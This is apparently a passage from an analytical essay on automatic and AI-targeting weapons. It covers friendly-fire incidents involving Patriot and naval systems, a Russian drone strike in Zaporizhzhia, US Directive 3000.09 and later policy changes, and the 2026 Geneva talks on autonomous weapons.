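There is less evidence about fatigue. Investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand what was happening, and Business Insider, which reviewed the report before its release, wrote that fatigue may have played a role. Neither account gives the number of hours the sailors had been awake. Fatigue is plausible because it was the middle of the night, after hours of combat, but a rested crew would still have had a faulty IFF and believed that every friendly jet had landed.

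An automatic system would have used the same bad IFF data, so it might well have fired too. A minimum-speed rule might have kept it from firing at a jet that was slowing to land, but the published accounts do not give the jets' speeds. The shootdown is strong evidence that leaving the decision to a human does not reliably prevent a false identification, but much weaker evidence that automatic firing would be safer, because people also decided not to fire at the third jet that night.

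In a similar mistake in February 2024, a German warship targeted an American Reaper drone, but a technical fault in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching it, Business Insider reports.

### Three jets over Kuwait

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait within minutes of each other. All six crew members ejected and survived. The American and Kuwaiti governments both called it friendly fire, but there was disagreement from the start about who had fired.

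The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the three US F-15s. It cited three people familiar with the investigation's first findings, and Reuters could not verify the claim, according to the Greek news site Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published on 5 March, instead says the general consensus points to a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot battery.

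The report about the F/A-18 is better supported, because it specifies how many missiles were fired and cites people who knew of the inquiry, whereas New Lines Magazine gives no source for the consensus. If the F/A-18 report is right, a pilot fired the missiles, and the losses are weak evidence about automatic weapons. If a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, it would matter whether it was in automatic mode, but neither account includes this detail. The US Army's decision to stop using that mode does not bind Kuwait.

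New Lines Magazine also doubts the Patriot explanation it reports, because the batteries were there mainly to stop ballistic missiles, which look different from an F-15 on radar. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because in 2003 a Patriot system misidentified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and a battery in Kuwait might have had permission to defend itself against such missiles too.

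The loss of three jets together suggests that separate IFF transponder failures were not the cause. If each transponder had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million times. A single fault in the equipment that queried them, or a code error that all three jets shared, could explain every missing reply. The shooter may also have received valid replies and ignored them, or never sent a query.

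### The explosion in Bahrain

On 9 March 2026 an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. Bahraini authorities first blamed an Iranian drone alone. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair conclude with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American Patriot interceptor passed over the neighbourhood at the time, and that its explosion caused most of the damage.

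They attribute the battery to the United States because it had stood near Riffa since at least 2009, while Bahrain had no Patriots of its own before 2024. Bahrain's two known sites also look different because they have paved roads and permanent buildings.

Their main evidence is a video filmed about a kilometre from the launchers. It shows the smoke of one interceptor rising steeply, then a second interceptor flying much lower and disappearing behind a building. A flash follows 1.3 seconds later. From the position of the building's roof, they calculated that the second interceptor disappeared 2 degrees above the horizontal. At a distance of 5.4 to 6.1 kilometres, it would have been about 190 to 210 metres above the camera, or roughly 240 metres above sea level, and still 1,000 to 1,700 metres short of the damaged streets. At an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 kilometres per second, it would have flown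 another 1,400 to 1,700 metres before the flash, which would put it above the neighbourhood at that moment.

The damage fits an explosion in the air. Satellite images show no crater, and fragments hit a house about 120 metres further along the interceptor's path. An Iranian Shahed drone usually explodes on impact, and nobody has produced debris from one.

This is better evidence of what exploded than of why the crew launched it. Lewis and colleagues consider four explanations, only one of which involves a false match.

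| Explanation | What went wrong | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The battery fired two interceptors at a real threat and the second malfunctioned | A component failed after launch | Most plausible |
| The interceptor hit a real drone at low altitude | The target was real, but the crew engaged it over homes | Less convincing without drone debris |
| The crew fired at a false radar return | A false match | Possible, with no specific evidence for it |
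| The interceptor missed, and the drone exploded over the homes | The defence failed to stop an attack | Unlikely, because it requires several coincidences |

Bahraini authorities later adopted the explanation that the interceptor had hit a drone. Lewis and colleagues consider a malfunction more likely, largely because the two interceptors took such different paths. They do not say whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. If the Army's ban on automatic mode applied that night, an operator ordered the launch, but no public account confirms this. If the interceptor malfunctioned, neither correct identification nor an operator's approval would have protected the people below.

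### Weapons that search for their targets

A Patriot battery waits for objects to enter its range. A loitering munition, such as the radar-hunting Harpy, is a small aircraft with a warhead. It flies over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Attack drones with cameras can attack vehicles, buildings or people in a similar way.

With most such drones, an operator watches the video and chooses the target. Some have software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight, so the drone can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* contrasts these with a newer kind that people send to an area, where it searches its own camera images for the types of object it has been trained to recognise.

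A drone that flies without a control link is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because software may navigate while a person still selects the target (Outlook India, 2026). International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the Russian V2U, which navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming disrupts satellite navigation. The same kind of onboard computer can also recognise targets, so it is hard to tell from the outside which of these tasks a drone performs.

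When the drone itself selects the target, it may do so an hour after activation and many kilometres away. The operator can know that a military truck was in a yard at launch, but not whether a bus has since parked there. Without a radio link, nobody can veto the attack, however long the veto window lasts.

The size of the search area also affects what the drone hits. Suppose a munition flies at 100 kilometres per hour and its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, so it searches 50 square kilometres in an hour. This area holds one enemy truck, which the software recognises 90% of the time, and 400 harmless vehicles, each with a 1 in 400 chance of a false match. The munition meets the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one that matches.

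It then hits the enemy truck about 57% of the time, hits a harmless vehicle 39% of the time, and finds nothing the remaining 4%. If planners could confine the search to the quarter of the area that contains the truck, and only 100 harmless vehicles were there, the chance of hitting a harmless vehicle would fall to about 13% with the same software. An area limit is therefore one of the most useful protections for a weapon like this, provided that the weapon can navigate well enough to stay within it.

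### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August, citing Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators, that people had sent the drone to the station and its software had then chosen the exact target, probably propane tanks.

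The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) presents these as the first documented civilian deaths from a drone of this kind. But Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says this would be the first documented case involving a Russian drone if the findings are confirmed, according to Rzeczpospolita. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting.

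The physical evidence includes a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that its maker, Nvidia, recognised from a photograph. Rzeczpospolita reports that investigators found such computers in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, while International Business Times says that debris from the July attack also contained one. If the computers came only from the earlier drones, investigators inferred that the July drone carried one because it resembled them.

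The drones also lacked antennas for remote control, so nobody was steering them by radio, but they could still have been following a programmed route to fixed coordinates. Better evidence of autonomous targeting came from the computer's memory, which was not encrypted. Experts found terrain photographs and code that, in their view, showed the system had learned to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the recognition software was readable.

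The recovered material is good evidence that Russia has built drones able to select a propane tank from camera images, but it remains an inference that the July drone did so. 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* (2026) reports that the drone narrowly missed the tank and hit the wall. A drone flying to slightly wrong coordinates could also have hit that wall, so the place where it exploded does not show whether it selected the tank from images. A log of the drone's last images and recognition scores would be much stronger evidence, but none of these accounts mentions one.

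Even if the software chose the target, it probably identified it correctly. Operators sent the drone to a petrol station, and it apparently attacked the kind of object it was trained to attack. Local officials told reporters that Russian drones in the area were targeting petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. On this account, the deaths resulted from what people set the drone to look for and where they sent it, so more accurate recognition would have made the attack more destructive. The case matters mainly because nobody could have called the drone off when people came into view.

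Bondar also cautions that the technology does not make a drone autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. In Zaporizhzhia, people still chose the area and the type of target, much as they do with a sea mine.

### Written thresholds and learned recognition

The invented ship's gun compares measurements with limits that engineers specified. An image-recognition network starts with the brightness and colour of each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers using weights, often millions of them, to produce a score for each type of object. Developers obtain the weights by training the network on thousands of labelled pictures. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the scores more accurate.

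A written rule normally still comes at the end, for example (with an invented number):

If the score for "propane tank" is at least 0.8, attack.

Anyone can read the network's threshold of 0.8, as they can the gun's limit of 200 metres per second. An engineer can look up which aircraft reach that speed, but nobody can look up which water tanks, buses or shadows would score 0.8, because the score describes the network's output rather than a physical property of the object.

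| Task | Written thresholds | Learned recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Predict errors | List in advance the objects whose measurements fall within the limits | Test the network on pictures, which reveals errors only for the kinds of scene tested |
| Inspect an error | Compare each logged reading with its limit | Replay the picture and see the score, with no clear reason for it |
| Correct an error | Move a limit or add a condition | Add pictures and retrain, then test everything again |

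The British inquiry into the Tornado shows the advantage of written criteria, because investigators could trace the error to one profile and say how to narrow it. If a neural network mistook a bus for a military truck, investigators might find that its training data included few buses, but they would have to retrain it to learn whether that was the cause.

Retraining can also create new errors. Suppose a network wrongly attacks 5% of water tanks and 0.1% of buses. In an area with 1,000 water tanks and 20,000 buses, it will attack 50 water tanks and 20 buses. If developers retrain it to make fewer errors on water tanks, that error rate might fall to 1% while the rate for buses rises to 0.5%. The network would then attack 10 water tanks and 100 buses, raising the total from 70 to 110. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 has more predictable effects, but it makes the weapon miss more targets,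 just as tightening the gun's limits does.

The code found in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so experts could read which types of object the system sought. To find out what else it would attack, they would have to run the network on many pictures, which they might be able to do on the recovered computer. According to 24ur, residents of Zaporizhzhia have begun to hang sloping plastic sheets over gas tanks to hide their shape from the drones' cameras. Testing the network on pictures of covered tanks could show whether the sheets work, at least until Russian developers add such pictures to the training set.

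Written rules are not always better than learned recognition. *Gettysburg* used conventional software, and its crew still did not know that IFF replies were getting stuck. A rule that engineers could inspect offers little protection if nobody inspects it or tells the crew about the faults. Learned recognition can also use differences that simple thresholds miss. For example, a camera system may distinguish a jet from a missile flying at the same speed by the jet's cockpit and large wings. International Business Times reports a claim that these systems can identify targets more precisely than a human remote pilot under battlefield conditions. The claim comes from their developers, though it may be true in scenes like those in the training pictures.

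It therefore seems sensible to use a learned recogniser as an additional condition alongside written limits on area, time, speed and IFF. The recogniser can then reject some false matches but cannot trigger an attack that breaks the other limits. A drone that relies mainly on its camera has fewer of these limits to prevent a mistaken attack.

### The case for faster defence against swarms

People who want faster automatic defences point to the number of attackers. Suppose 40 drones approach a ship at 50 metres per second and its gun can hit them from 2 kilometres away, which gives it 40 seconds to fire. If the gun needs two seconds for each drone, it can shoot down 20, but if an operator takes five seconds to approve each shot, it can shoot down only eight. The delay lets 12 more drones through, any of which could kill people on board.

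The advocates also think such a hurried approval would add little. Montgomery and Hawley make a similar case for automation against missiles. Automation has a further advantage against drones. Attack drones carry no crew, and because many are small and slow, designers can write a target profile that excludes fast jets. A false match would then more often destroy a bird or a friendly drone than kill a pilot, although helicopters and light aircraft can fly at similar speeds.

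Ukraine's defence ministry presents AI as a way to recognise targets and decide faster while operators remain in charge. Outlook India reports that in June 2026 the ministry described interceptor drones that guide themselves to an incoming drone after an operator selects it and orders the attack. The operator can use outside information to identify the target, while the interceptor does the steering, because people are slow at it and jamming may cut them off. Because operators must still select each target, a large enough swarm would eventually overwhelm them.

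The weak point in the case for full automation is that friendly aircraft fly in the same areas as the drones. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, commanders reassigned strike jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Later in the war with Iran, an American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot survived. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that investigators were considering friendly fire, possibly from another American fighter, but had not ruled out enemy fire or mechanical failure. An American official said that near misses between friendly forces were common there because defenders fly so close to the drones and missiles that "it's hard to tell what's what".

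A commander could reduce this danger by setting the gun to fire automatically at small, slow objects in a zone near the ship and keeping friendly aircraft out of that zone until the attack ends. If the aircraft have to chase drones into the zone, the commander loses much of the benefit and needs either reliable IFF or a person with time to check each target.

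## Who may let a weapon fire by itself, 2012–2026

A commander who wants a gun to fire automatically at anything small and slow near the ship has to decide who may switch it on, within what limits, and who must switch it off. Armed forces settle part of this through the weapons control status.

### Hold, tight and free

American and NATO air-defence units use three statuses. The last column applies them to the invented ship's gun.

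| Status | What the unit may fire at | What it means for the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order | Semi-automatic mode, unless the commander counts automatic fire as self-defence |
| Weapons tight | Only targets it has positively identified as hostile | Automatic mode only if the criteria include evidence of hostility |
| Weapons free | Any target it has not positively identified as friendly | Automatic mode with the existing criteria |

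The order that *Gettysburg* reportedly had in December 2024 amounts to weapons free.

In American doctrine, the officer responsible for air defence across a region normally sets the status and can delegate that power. Subordinates can usually impose a stricter status on their own units but not a looser one. A local officer may have reason to restrict fire because a friendly helicopter is due, but seldom knows enough about the region's other traffic to let a unit fire at everything unidentified. Units keep the right of self-defence under every status, and a Patriot battery with no role against aircraft was acting under that right when it shot down the Tornado in 2003.

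The status is an order to people, and announcing a new one does not change the settings in the gun's computer. The gun checks only whether an object is fast, near, on a threatening course and not answering IFF. These checks do not identify the object as hostile unless the rules of engagement accept its movement as proof. If the commander changes the status from free to tight and the crew forgets to change the mode, the gun keeps operating as it did under the old status.

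Engineers could adapt the gun to weapons tight by adding a firing condition, such as detecting a radar signal typical of a missile's seeker. Suppose the gun detects this signal from 70% of the missiles that match its existing conditions, and wrongly detects it from 1% of the harmless tracks that match them. The rate of false matches falls from one in 50,000 to one in 5 million, but the gun engages only about two-thirds of real attacks instead of 95%. A commander might accept this tradeoff where friendly fighters are nearby and other weapons can shoot down the missiles that the gun does not engage.

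### One delegation, from commander to gun

In this invented example, the air defence commander for several ships keeps them at weapons tight. At 20:00, after a warning of missile attacks, the commander declares weapons free until 06:00, but only for objects flying below 100 metres within 8 kilometres of one ship. The commander also orders friendly aircraft to stay out of that zone.

The ship's captain narrows the permission. The gun may be in automatic mode only while the ship stays within a specified square of open water, may fire only into the quarter of the horizon that faces the enemy, and must return to semi-automatic mode after an hour unless someone renews the permission. The watch officer may activate the gun within these limits but may not widen them. At 02:10 the watch officer switches the gun to automatic mode.

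Nobody in this chain can pass on more authority than they have, so the gun may fire only when it is within every limit. If the ship leaves the square at 02:40, the permission ends then, even though half the hour remains.

Permission for a gun to fire by itself is safest when it ends as the officer who gave it goes off watch, so that the next officer has to reactivate the gun after a briefing. If officers pass on a given fact at 95% of handovers, a fault discovered at the start of the day has a 74% chance of still being known after six handovers. Having to reactivate the gun gives each new officer a reason to go through a checklist.

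The watch officer should also be required to withdraw the permission when there are clear grounds, because an officer who is only allowed to do so may wait for advice. Such grounds would include a failed IFF transmitter, a friendly aircraft entering the zone, and an operator who can no longer watch the display. The permission also has to end automatically in case the officer falls asleep. The gun could return to semi-automatic mode unless the operator presses a button every ten minutes, much as some trains brake if the driver stops responding.

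At 300 harmless tracks a day, about two come within range in ten minutes, and the chance of a false match among them is about 0.004%. Over eight hours of sleep, the chance is 0.2%. The drawback is that the gun will not fire at a real missile once it has changed mode. Pressing the button also doesn't prove that the person has looked at the display, only that somebody is awake.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

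The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012, and revised it on 25 January 2023. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, compared the two versions paragraph by paragraph.

The central requirement in both is that designers leave people able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, calls this phrase a centrepiece of the American position in talks at the United Nations. The word "appropriate" does not require a person to approve each shot, and the department could argue that a well-informed decision to activate the gun is enough judgment.

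The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its engagements within a set time, and the revision added a geographic area and other constraints that the commander intends. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing, so it must stop if the operator is asleep. Scharre reads this as barring the department from fielding an autonomous weapon with no bounds in time and space.

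The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the department to test a weapon realistically before fielding it, including against an enemy who adapts. The 2012 version said these measures should "ensure" that weapons work as intended, and the new version changed this to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls softer. The new wording is also more accurate, since the error rate could still be one in 1,000 even after 3,000 trials without a failure. The directive also requires controls that show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. A display that met this requirement could have shown the tactical director near Karbala that ordering the launchers to "ready" would fire them.

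Once a weapon is in use, the armed services must monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it behaves in ways they did not intend. These requirements address the problem of a firing rule that suited the open ocean but not a coast near an airfield, provided someone notices the change.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires a new review. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense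 can waive the review. The 2023 text replaced the 2012 text's "and" with "or" in the list of officials who can request a waiver, so in theory one of them can now ask without the others.

The review covers autonomous weapons but not purely semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The revision defines such a group for the first time, so that it includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the document. If people send out a drone to find propane tanks in general, as Russia reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia, the drone would count as an autonomous weapon even though people chose the type of target.

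It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. The Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a defence official declined to discuss individual weapons. The finding could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, that developers avoided proposing one, or that the reviews were secret. Breaking Defense judged that the revision made the process clearer without adding major new limits.

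### A supervised gun with a sleeping supervisor

Many defensive weapons do not need the senior review. The department exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once. The targets must be "materiel" (equipment rather than people). Scharre lists aircraft among the examples, so the exemption can cover a gun that targets crewed aircraft.

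Labelling a weapon semi-autonomous does not exempt it from review if it has an automatic mode. Scharre cites Aegis and Patriot as weapons with such modes and says they must go through review, but the exemption for supervised defence still seems to cover them in their usual roles.

The 2023 revision widened the exemption. Under the 2012 version, people had to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now a supervised weapon may defend a base from another location over a network. It may also defend an uncrewed vessel or vehicle, and in that case the exemption does not require the attack to be fast or massive. Supervision of a weapon on an uncrewed vessel depends entirely on a radio link.

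The exemption may cover a weapon whose operator is asleep, depending on which words in the directive are given priority. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon only by its design, so on one reading a captain could let the whole crew sleep and stay within the exemption.

No published ruling settles the question, but the better reading is that the exemption does not let the captain leave the gun in automatic mode while everybody sleeps. The exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, and the captain would be planning to use it without supervision. Senior commanders must also use weapons in a manner consistent with their operators' training and with doctrine, and may not employ them outside the exempt uses without specific approval. If an operator dozed off against orders, the weapon would not need a new review, because the captain had planned for supervision,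 but a friendly pilot nearby would face the same danger.

Even an operator who is awake may be too slow. The directive requires that operators be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not define how much damage that is. Suppose six friendly jets match the gun's criteria. The gun fires at the first jet five seconds after the alarm and at another every five seconds, and the operator needs 12 seconds to stop it. Two jets are lost, compared with all six if the operator were asleep. The department could call the loss of two jets acceptable in a war and keep the exemption, even though the operator could never have saved the first one.

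The same problem arises if the link to a distant operator fails. The department lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, but the directive does not specifically require a defensive weapon to stop firing when it loses contact with its supervisor. A timer like the ten-minute button would make the weapon stop, but it would also leave the base or vessel undefended whenever an enemy jams the link.

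### Judgment before activation, or at every shot

One view is that people exercise enough control when they decide to activate a weapon. A captain who chooses the hour, the zone and the type of target can consult intelligence officers, check the flight schedule and clear friendly aircraft out of the way. An operator with five seconds to decide has no time for any of this. Armies have also long used weapons that nobody can recall. A gunner cannot stop a shell in flight, for example, but people still hold the gunner responsible for where it lands.

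This argument is strong for short periods but weakens quickly over longer ones. Suppose that in any hour there is a 2% chance of an event that would have changed the captain's mind, such as an IFF fault or a diverted airliner. The chance that the decision is still sound is then 98% after one hour, 85% after eight and 3% after a week. A shell in flight for a minute is therefore a poor precedent for a gun left in automatic mode all night, and a worse one for a mine.

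Short permissions also carry risk, because people sometimes make mistakes when they activate weapons. If an officer enters a wrong limit once in 500 activations, a gun that must be reactivated every hour will have a wrong limit about once every three weeks. Each mistake would last only an hour, however, so hourly renewal is still much safer than leaving the gun active for a month.

Others want a person to approve each attack, or at least to be able to stop it. People can recognise things that no designer foresaw, as Petrov did when he doubted that a war would start with five missiles. A named person who chose to attack can also be held responsible for it. In a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, the AI company Anthropic took a version of this position, arguing that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

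When time is short, requiring a person to approve an attack works very differently from letting a person veto it, though the two are often treated as similar safeguards. If the person doesn't respond, a gun that needs approval does not fire, but a gun that can only be vetoed does. The table assumes that an operator who answers in time makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the object is harmless or a missile. The percentages are shares of the objects that meet the gun's criteria.

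| Operator | Rule | False matches fired on | Real missiles fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers in time | Approve or veto | 10% | 90% |
| Answers in time half the time | Must approve | 5% | 45% |
| Answers in time half the time | May veto | 55% | 95% |
| Asleep | Must approve | 0% | 0% |
| Asleep | May veto | 100% | 100% |

With enough time, the two rules give the same result. With a veto window of a few seconds, the rule, more than the operator's skill, determines whether the ship loses its defence or a friendly aircraft loses its protection. Requiring approval is therefore sensible when a decision can wait for minutes, as it could aboard *Vincennes*, but it can be fatal to the crew when a supersonic missile has just come over the horizon.

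The assumed error rate is also optimistic, because it suits an operator with independent information. In the earlier example, an operator with only the gun's own display stopped just one false match in five, and people who monitor automation through long quiet periods also lose attention. Anyone who defends human approval of each attack therefore has to ask that the operator also have time and a source of information that can show when the machine is wrong.

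Scharre's 2016 study of operational risk raises a problem for both views, because some accidents will happen however carefully people write the rules. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect each other in ways nobody predicted, and when the system is also tightly coupled, each step triggers the next too quickly for people to understand a problem and interrupt it.

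An automatic gun fits that description well. On *Gettysburg*, a software fault, a network failure, reduced radar coverage and a mistaken label combined in a way that no single safeguard was designed to catch. People aboard still had minutes to notice. An automatic weapon would have gone through the same sequence in seconds, and the same failure could have occurred on other ships with the same software.

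If each weapon has even a small chance of an accident every year, accidents are inevitable in the long run, but better rules can make them rarer. Suppose a navy keeps 100 automatic guns in service for ten years. If each has a 1% chance of a serious accident per year, at least one accident is practically certain. If better rules and engineering reduce that chance to 0.01%, the chance of any accident over the ten years falls to about 10%. Critics of Perrow point to the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where crews have kept accidents rare in a complex and hurried setting. But those crews rely on watching each other constantly, and an unattended weapon has no crew to do this.

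The most useful lesson from Scharre's argument is to limit how much harm one mistake can do. A commander could make the gun stop after a single engagement and wait for a new order. With the six friendly jets, that would save five even if the operator were asleep. But it would also stop only one of six incoming missiles, so the commander would need a different limit during a heavy attack, perhaps allowing fire only within a small zone free of friendly aircraft. Approving each shot remains the better safeguard when there is time.

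### What Washington changed in 2026

In April 2026, without announcing it, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg later reviewed the document, and NDTV ran Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

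The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any weapon. The document warns against relying too much on AI output and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. Its appendix cautions that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". The operator on *Gettysburg* who reported a friendly jet by pressing a button instead of speaking is an example of this problem.

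A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Even if this is accurate, it covers only AI, not the weapons most likely to fire while a crew sleeps. Phalanx, for example, has selected targets by itself since 1980 using simple rules about how objects move.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The update was to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could bring a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

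The deadline for the update passed without any widely reported new edition, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the policy without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether the exemption for supervised defence has widened or narrowed.

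The memorandum also requires AI for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Like the exemption for supervised weapons, this definition can cover a system designed to be monitored and corrected even when nobody is doing so. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, set a more demanding test. He says in the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

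On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered work on drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets targets of 7 January for a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. According to the memo, if Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

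The command is still a plan. The president can create it under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation and some of the spending powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command that could run its own operational tests. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is uncertain.

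The proposed command's testing authority deserves more attention than it has received. A headquarters whose success depends on fielding drones quickly has a reason to accept short tests, which reveal little about rare errors even when run honestly. The 2023 directive gives the Pentagon's separate test office a role in judging autonomous weapons. If Congress creates the command, it would be prudent to keep that office's power to reject a test.

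Monitoring of fielded systems is already weak in places. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once in service. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to estimate reliably how common these problems are across all 300, and some were not weapons. But even a few gaps in monitoring matter, because a commander needs it to learn that an IFF fault has spread across a fleet.

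The White House also asked for standard methods of testing AI for national security, including ways to verify that a system meets requirements. These methods could become the basis for certifying weapons. A certificate would be most useful if it covered one mode in one kind of environment with a stated number of operators awake, because a single certificate for a whole gun would give a ship's captain almost no help in deciding whether the crew could safely sleep. The invented gun might then be certified for automatic mode in the open ocean with a full watch, but not near an airfield or with everyone asleep.

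### The review conference in Geneva

American rules bind only American forces. Since 2013, governments have discussed international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Existing law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to protect them, whatever weapon they use. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need their own rules, and whether those rules should be binding.

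The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a treaty to prohibit or restrict these weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks were held under an existing treaty that has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

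Among the opponents, Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The United States declined to support binding rules. Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which both sides use increasingly autonomous drones, supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). That is some evidence against the claim that only countries at peace can risk accepting such rules, although Ukraine may have expected a protocol to still permit the weapons it needs.

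The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on immediate negotiations. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. It pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. That committee can vote without consensus, but its votes do not oblige any state to negotiate.

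A gun that fires at missiles would probably come under the Red Cross's restrictions rather than its ban, since its targets are objects and its firing rule is fairly predictable in the right surroundings. For a sleeping crew, the important question would be whether the restrictions required someone to supervise the gun in automatic mode or only required a way to switch it off. The American directive also leaves this question open, and the experts could settle it for weapons in general without agreeing on a ban.

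UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, warned that the delay puts civilians at risk, A News reports. Some observers and former military officials think governments should be ready to negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Willing countries could then agree on binding rules without Russia's consent. But the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out, as they did from both of those treaties.
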